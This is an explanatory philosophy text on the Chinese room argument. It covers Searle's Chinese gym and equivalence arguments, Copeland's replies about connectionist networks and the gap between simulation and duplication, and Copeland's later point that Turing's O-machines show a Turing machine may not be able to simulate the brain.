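According to the virtual mind reply, a running program creates a mind distinct from both the man and the system, as a video game character is distinct from the console. Such a mind would not be part of the man, so the part-of principle would not rule it out even if it were true. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out a program could produce an understanding that has no effect on that person's consciousness.

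Pruss (2022) argues in *Chinese room thought experiments* that anyone who thinks computers can have minds should expect that one computer could run two minds isolated from each other. These could be two persons, or one person with two centres of understanding. If they are one person, the man does understand Chinese but cannot say so in English.

Pruss sees problems with both views. If there is one person for each piece of hardware, it is unclear how many persons there are when the two minds run on separate pieces of silicon glued together. If there are two persons, persons seem to be software processes, and we would cease to exist whenever we slept deeply enough. But these problems arise for any computer running two minds, and Pruss thinks the Chinese room adds no further difficulty.

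Causey tries to rule out a Chinese-speaking homunculus by applying Searle's argument to it. He imagines another man taking the homunculus's place and running the program that supposedly enables it to understand Chinese. The man would not understand Chinese, so Causey infers that the homunculus doesn't either. He repeats the argument for any smaller homunculus inside it until there are none left. But at each stage he assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the homunculus he replaced didn't either, which is the kind of step that Copeland disputes.

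A commenter called Colin, evidently Causey, put this argument to Pruss under his post. Pruss answered that the Chinese-speaking mind would consist in the running of a program rather than run one itself, so there would be no inner operator for another man to replace. Colin agreed that his objection did not apply to this view, and that the Chinese room would be inconclusive if the view were correct. He now preferred a different argument against strong AI, that nothing counts as a computation unless an observer interprets it as one.

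## The Chinese gym and Copeland's answer to it

The story programs that Searle discussed in 1980 followed rules that programmers had written. By 1990 many researchers had turned to connectionist networks, which consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. Researchers train such a network by adjusting the weights instead of writing rules for it. Searle argued in 1990 that the Chinese room refutes strong AI for networks too. He gave two arguments, and Copeland replied to both in the *Synthese* article.

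### How a connectionist network works

To explain networks, Copeland describes a unit, A, that receives connections from three others, B, C and D. Each unit is either on or off. The connections have weights of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so D affects A three times as much as B does. When all three are on, A's total input is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A connection with a positive weight is excitatory and one with a negative weight is inhibitory. If the connection from C had a weight of −2, the total would be 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

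A unit turns on when its total input reaches its threshold. Copeland doesn't specify A's threshold, but if it is 3, A turns on when the total is 6 and stays off when the total is 2. With the inhibitory connection, A would turn on only if C were off, when the total would be the 4 supplied by B and D.

To use a network, an operator fixes each unit of the input layer as on or off. These units switch others on and off, which affect others in turn, until the network settles into a stable state. The operator can then read the result from the output layer. In one famous experiment, the input encoded an English verb and the output encoded its past tense.

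Copeland illustrates training with a network that has to reverse its input pattern. The trainer might choose 50 patterns at random and compare each output unit with what it should be. If a unit is off when it should be on, the trainer strengthens the excitatory connections that reach it from active units and adjusts the inhibitory ones so that the unit is more likely to turn on next time. If it is on when it should be off, the trainer does the opposite. After up to several hundred rounds with the same patterns, the network can also reverse patterns it was not trained on. Churchland and Churchland point out that people can train a network to compute a function they cannot state themselves, provided they have examples of it.

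Copeland and the Churchlands deny that such networks work by manipulating symbols. The units excite and inhibit one another, and symbol manipulation is only one thing a network might learn to do. Copeland admits that no exact definition separates symbolic computation from other kinds, and thinks one can only compare a new case with clear examples.

### Acting out a network with people

Searle's Chinese gym is an imagined hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of a network's units and connections. Copeland adds that the players do this by handing each other tokens, green for excitatory connections and red for inhibitory ones. The number of tokens stands for the connection's weight. Each player has a list of who should get his tokens and how many.

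To act out the unit described above, B gives A one green token, C gives him two and D gives him three. A counts six, which is above his threshold of three, so he hands out tokens according to his own list. If the connection from C is inhibitory, C gives him two red tokens instead, which cancel two of the four green ones. That leaves A with two, so he does nothing. During training, the players change the numbers on their lists when the trainer shouts instructions.

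According to Searle, no one in the gym speaks Chinese, and the gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. Yet with the right adjustments it could answer questions in Chinese correctly.

Searle's equivalence argument does not depend on the gym. A serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can. In 1990 researchers usually ran their networks on serial machines because parallel ones were rare. The man in the room could therefore do a network's computations by himself. Searle argued that if doing these computations doesn't make the man understand Chinese, they cannot make the network understand it either.

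The name "Chinese gym" sometimes refers to an older thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the Chinese nation". In 1978 Ned Block imagined giving every citizen of China a list of phone numbers to call whenever their own phone rang, so that the pattern of calls matched the firing of neurons in a brain. Block was questioning functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. He asked whether the population could collectively be in pain when no individual was. The citizens in his example could speak any language, whereas Searle's players must not know Chinese.

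The encyclopedia also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich that is closer to Searle's subject. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

### From the players to the gym

Copeland divides the gym argument into two inferences:

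- Premise: No individual player understands Chinese.
- Intermediate conclusion: The gym as a whole does not understand Chinese.
- Final conclusion: The network that the gym simulates does not understand Chinese.

Searle infers that the gym does not understand Chinese because none of its players do, just as he infers that the system does not because the man does not. Copeland thinks the inference is even more obviously invalid for the gym, since the man carries out every step of the program, whereas a player only counts tokens and passes them on. Churchland and Churchland raise the same objection, noting that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

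Searle may not have intended this inference. His article puts the claim about the whole gym next to the claim about the players, but he does not say that one follows from the other. Searle also accepted that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, as brains have features that single neurons lack. His only objection was that this has nothing to do with computation. So he seems to grant that the players' ignorance does not settle whether the gym understands.

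Searle's claim about the whole gym must then rest on something else, presumably his axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Copeland and the Churchlands could object that a network isn't a syntactic system. But this is a weak defence if "syntactic" means only that the rules ignore meaning, since the rule for unit A involves only numbers. The axiom would then cover networks as well as programs, but the gym would be no better evidence for it than the room was.

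### From the gym to the network

Copeland expects many readers to feel sure that the gym understands nothing, even if they reject Searle's argument for it. If they are right, it still doesn't follow that the network understands nothing, because the gym only simulates the network.

Searle himself had often warned against confusing the two. A computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and a simulation of burning petrol will not drive a car. Searle added that nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. According to Copeland, such examples show that this form of argument is invalid:

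- S is a simulation of X.
- X can do a certain thing.
- Therefore S can do it.

To contrapose an argument, one swaps its conclusion with one of its premises and negates both. Here that gives:

- S is a simulation of X.
- S cannot do a certain thing.
- Therefore X cannot do it.

If an argument is invalid, so is its contrapositive. Suppose we infer that a simulation has a property because the thing it simulates has it. A storm can make people wet, so we would conclude that a program simulating the storm can too, which is false. The contrapositive infers that the thing simulated lacks a property because the simulation lacks it. The program can't make people wet, so we would conclude that the storm can't either, which is also false. Searle argues in this second way when he infers that the network doesn't understand Chinese because the gym simulating it doesn't, so his own examples of simulation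 count against his argument.

Copeland finds the same problem in the equivalence argument. He reconstructs it using a network, C, that supposedly understands Chinese:

- The man in the room can simulate C.
- Simulating C does not enable the man to understand Chinese.
- Therefore C cannot understand Chinese.

Copeland accepts that the man can simulate C, because the man can do whatever an ordinary serial computer does, and such a computer with unlimited resources can simulate any network. But the man is only part of what simulates C, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole simulation understands nothing. Even if the simulation understands nothing, C might still understand Chinese.

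The original Chinese room is a symbol manipulator, not a simulation of one, so the argument does not need to infer from a simulation to the thing simulated. Similarly, someone who alphabetizes a pile of cards by following a program's rules has really sorted them. Copeland thinks Searle needed that inference for networks because most of them do not compute with symbols, so a man shuffling symbols can only simulate them.

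### What the equivalence argument was meant to prove

Copeland's reconstruction leaves out Searle's qualification "solely by virtue of doing the computations". Searle wrote that if the man does not understand Chinese solely by virtue of doing the computations, then neither do the machines. This wording leaves open that C understands Chinese for some other reason, such as what it is made of. Copeland says that either of Searle's arguments, if it worked, would refute the general claim that some kind of network can think, but as Searle worded it, the equivalence argument would prove less than that.

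The qualification also gives Searle a reason to treat minds differently from storms. Supporters of strong AI think that understanding is a computation, so they have to say that anything that carries out the same computation understands. Nobody thinks a storm is a computation, so nobody expects a simulated storm to be wet. Searle can use the strong AI claim against its supporters without believing it himself.

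Copeland anticipates this reply and agrees that an exact simulation of a computation is that computation. So if a sufficiently exact simulation of a network did not understand Chinese, the network would not understand it either. But simulations range from poor to exact, and someone who believes that thinking is computation need not believe that every rough simulation of a thinker thinks.

According to Damper, Copeland's 1993 book distinguishes simulations that duplicate what they simulate from those that do not. Damper illustrates this with a car computer that replaces a mechanical engine controller. The computer adjusts the fuel mixture by simulating the old controller, so it really controls the engine. Damper adds that this is true only if the sensors and the devices that adjust the engine count as part of the simulation.

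Whether the man's simulation of a network is exact enough depends on how he does it. Searle's premise that serial machines can compute the same functions as parallel ones implies only that the man and the network will give the same answers. One person may work out 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens and another by remembering a times table. They get the same result by different computations.

However, the man could do more than match the network's answers. He could work out the state of every unit, one after another, as a serial computer does when it runs a network. Anyone who thinks a network running on such a computer could understand Chinese can hardly object that the man's simulation is too rough. Searle's argument against that person still leaves a gap between the man and the system, but that person can no longer appeal to the distinction between simulation and duplication.

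### Could the gym be an exact simulation?

Copeland thinks it is wholly unrealistic to suppose that people in a gym could exactly simulate a network able to answer questions in Chinese. He says such a network might have as many as 10<sup>15</sup> connections.

Churchland and Churchland say the human brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with an average of more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, which makes at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections. They assign a person to each neuron and a fast-running child to each connection, so the gym needs at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. Copeland's token scheme needs no runners, but a gym with one player for each of the brain's neurons would still need about twelve times the world's present population, and each player would have to deal with a thousand or more others.

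A network may not need to be as large as a brain to converse in Chinese. Some large language models, also trained networks, do so with fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> weights, less than a thousandth of Copeland's figure. Acting one out by hand would still be hopeless. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the appeal of thought experiments like the Chinese room and Block's nation depends on how we picture the system. If a fast silicon chip did the work of the nation's citizens, the logic of Block's argument would be the same, but people's intuitions would often change. This is a reason not to infer much about a network from our intuitions about a hall full of people.

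Copeland thinks Searle would be mistaken to call the numbers irrelevant on the grounds that the gym is a thought experiment and he can stipulate that the players simulate the network exactly. Readers feel sure that the gym understands nothing because they picture ordinary people with pockets full of tokens. A world in which such people could exactly simulate a network with 10<sup>15</sup> connections would be very different from ours, and Copeland has no firm intuitions about what could happen there.

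Copeland's kidnapping story is far-fetched too, so this may seem unfair. But Copeland can accept the philosopher Roy Sorensen's view, reported by Damper, that being far-fetched is not in itself a fault in a thought experiment. In the kidnapping story, a logician could check whether the proofs on the screen are correct, and the man can say whether he knows how to produce them. In the gym, readers have to judge whether a vast crowd understands something that none of its members does, with no comparable way to check. If Searle relies on intuition for that judgement, making the story stranger weakens his evidence.

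Copeland makes a related complaint about Searle's remark that if the brain were a digital computer, a working copy of it could be built from almost anything, including pigeons, or cats and mice and cheese. He argues that the theory that the brain is a computer does not imply this, because the properties of matter limit what can be made into a computer. Searle had allowed for such limits in 1990, when he wrote that a program can run on any substance able to carry it. Defenders of strong AI therefore need to claim only that pigeons would think if they could be organised into a brain, not that they could be.

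### Would a large enough gym understand Chinese?

Churchland and Churchland say that a gym of people, if built on the necessary scale with all its pathways modelled faithfully on a human brain, might be a slow and oddly made but working brain. They argue that, without evidence to the contrary, one should assume it would think if given the right inputs. They add that it might not, since their theory of how brains work could be wrong. They do not extend this view to Searle's room, because they think a network does a different and more promising kind of computation.

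Penrose came to the opposite conclusion in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, to support his objection to the virtual mind reply. He objected that any understanding produced should affect the consciousness of whoever runs the program.

That objection is more persuasive when applied to one man doing all the work than to a crowd in which each person does very little. The encyclopedia describes an example that counts against it, in which David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and aware of the chemical signals it sends and receives. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, and they would be wrong. The example shows that what seems plausible to the people in a gym would be poor evidence of whether they together produced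 an understander, though it does not show that they would produce one.

In 1980, Searle had already considered a detailed simulation of the brain. In the version described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal structure of the neurons' firing.

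The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this judgement depends both on the man's failure to understand and on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things. Searle's judgement about the gym depends on a similar intuition unless he infers it from the players' ignorance or from his axiom.

### Can a Turing machine simulate the brain?

Searle and the Churchlands assumed that an ordinary digital computer could in principle simulate the brain. Five years after the *Synthese* article, Copeland argued in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that they had no good reason to assume that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, could do this.

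In 1992 Searle considered it trivially true that a digital computer can simulate a brain. He relied on Church's thesis, also called the Church–Turing thesis, which he took to mean that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. Copeland replied that the thesis concerns human calculation. It is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mathematician can calculate with pencil and paper by following exact instructions that require no insight. It does not cover what other machines can calculate, or whether a Turing machine can simulate a brain.

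Turing had described a more powerful kind of machine, the O-machine, in his 1938 doctoral thesis. An O-machine is a Turing machine with at least one additional basic operation, called an oracle, that supplies the values of a function no Turing machine can compute. One such function is the halting function, whose value is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually stops when started with a given number, and 0 if it does not. An O-machine with the right oracle could compute this function for every case while still following a finite program step by step.

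If the brain were an O-machine of this kind, the man in the room could not run its program, because nobody can carry out the oracle's operations with pencil and paper. The Chinese room argument therefore could not show that such a program is insufficient for a mind, even though the program would be as formal as any other. Searle could still appeal to his axiom about syntax and semantics, but the room would not support it in this case.

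Copeland finds the same mistake in the Churchlands' 1990 article. They wrote that results by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church imply that a standard computer, given the right program and enough time and memory, can compute any rule-governed function. But Turing had proved that no standard computer can compute the halting function, which is rule-governed.

The equivalence argument still applies to ordinary networks despite the O-machine, because Copeland had accepted in 1993 that a serial computer with unlimited resources can simulate them. The O-machine matters only if brains do something that ordinary networks cannot. Copeland does not claim that they do, but he says that researchers have speculated for decades about physical processes that no Turing machine could simulate, and that whether any exist is an empirical question.
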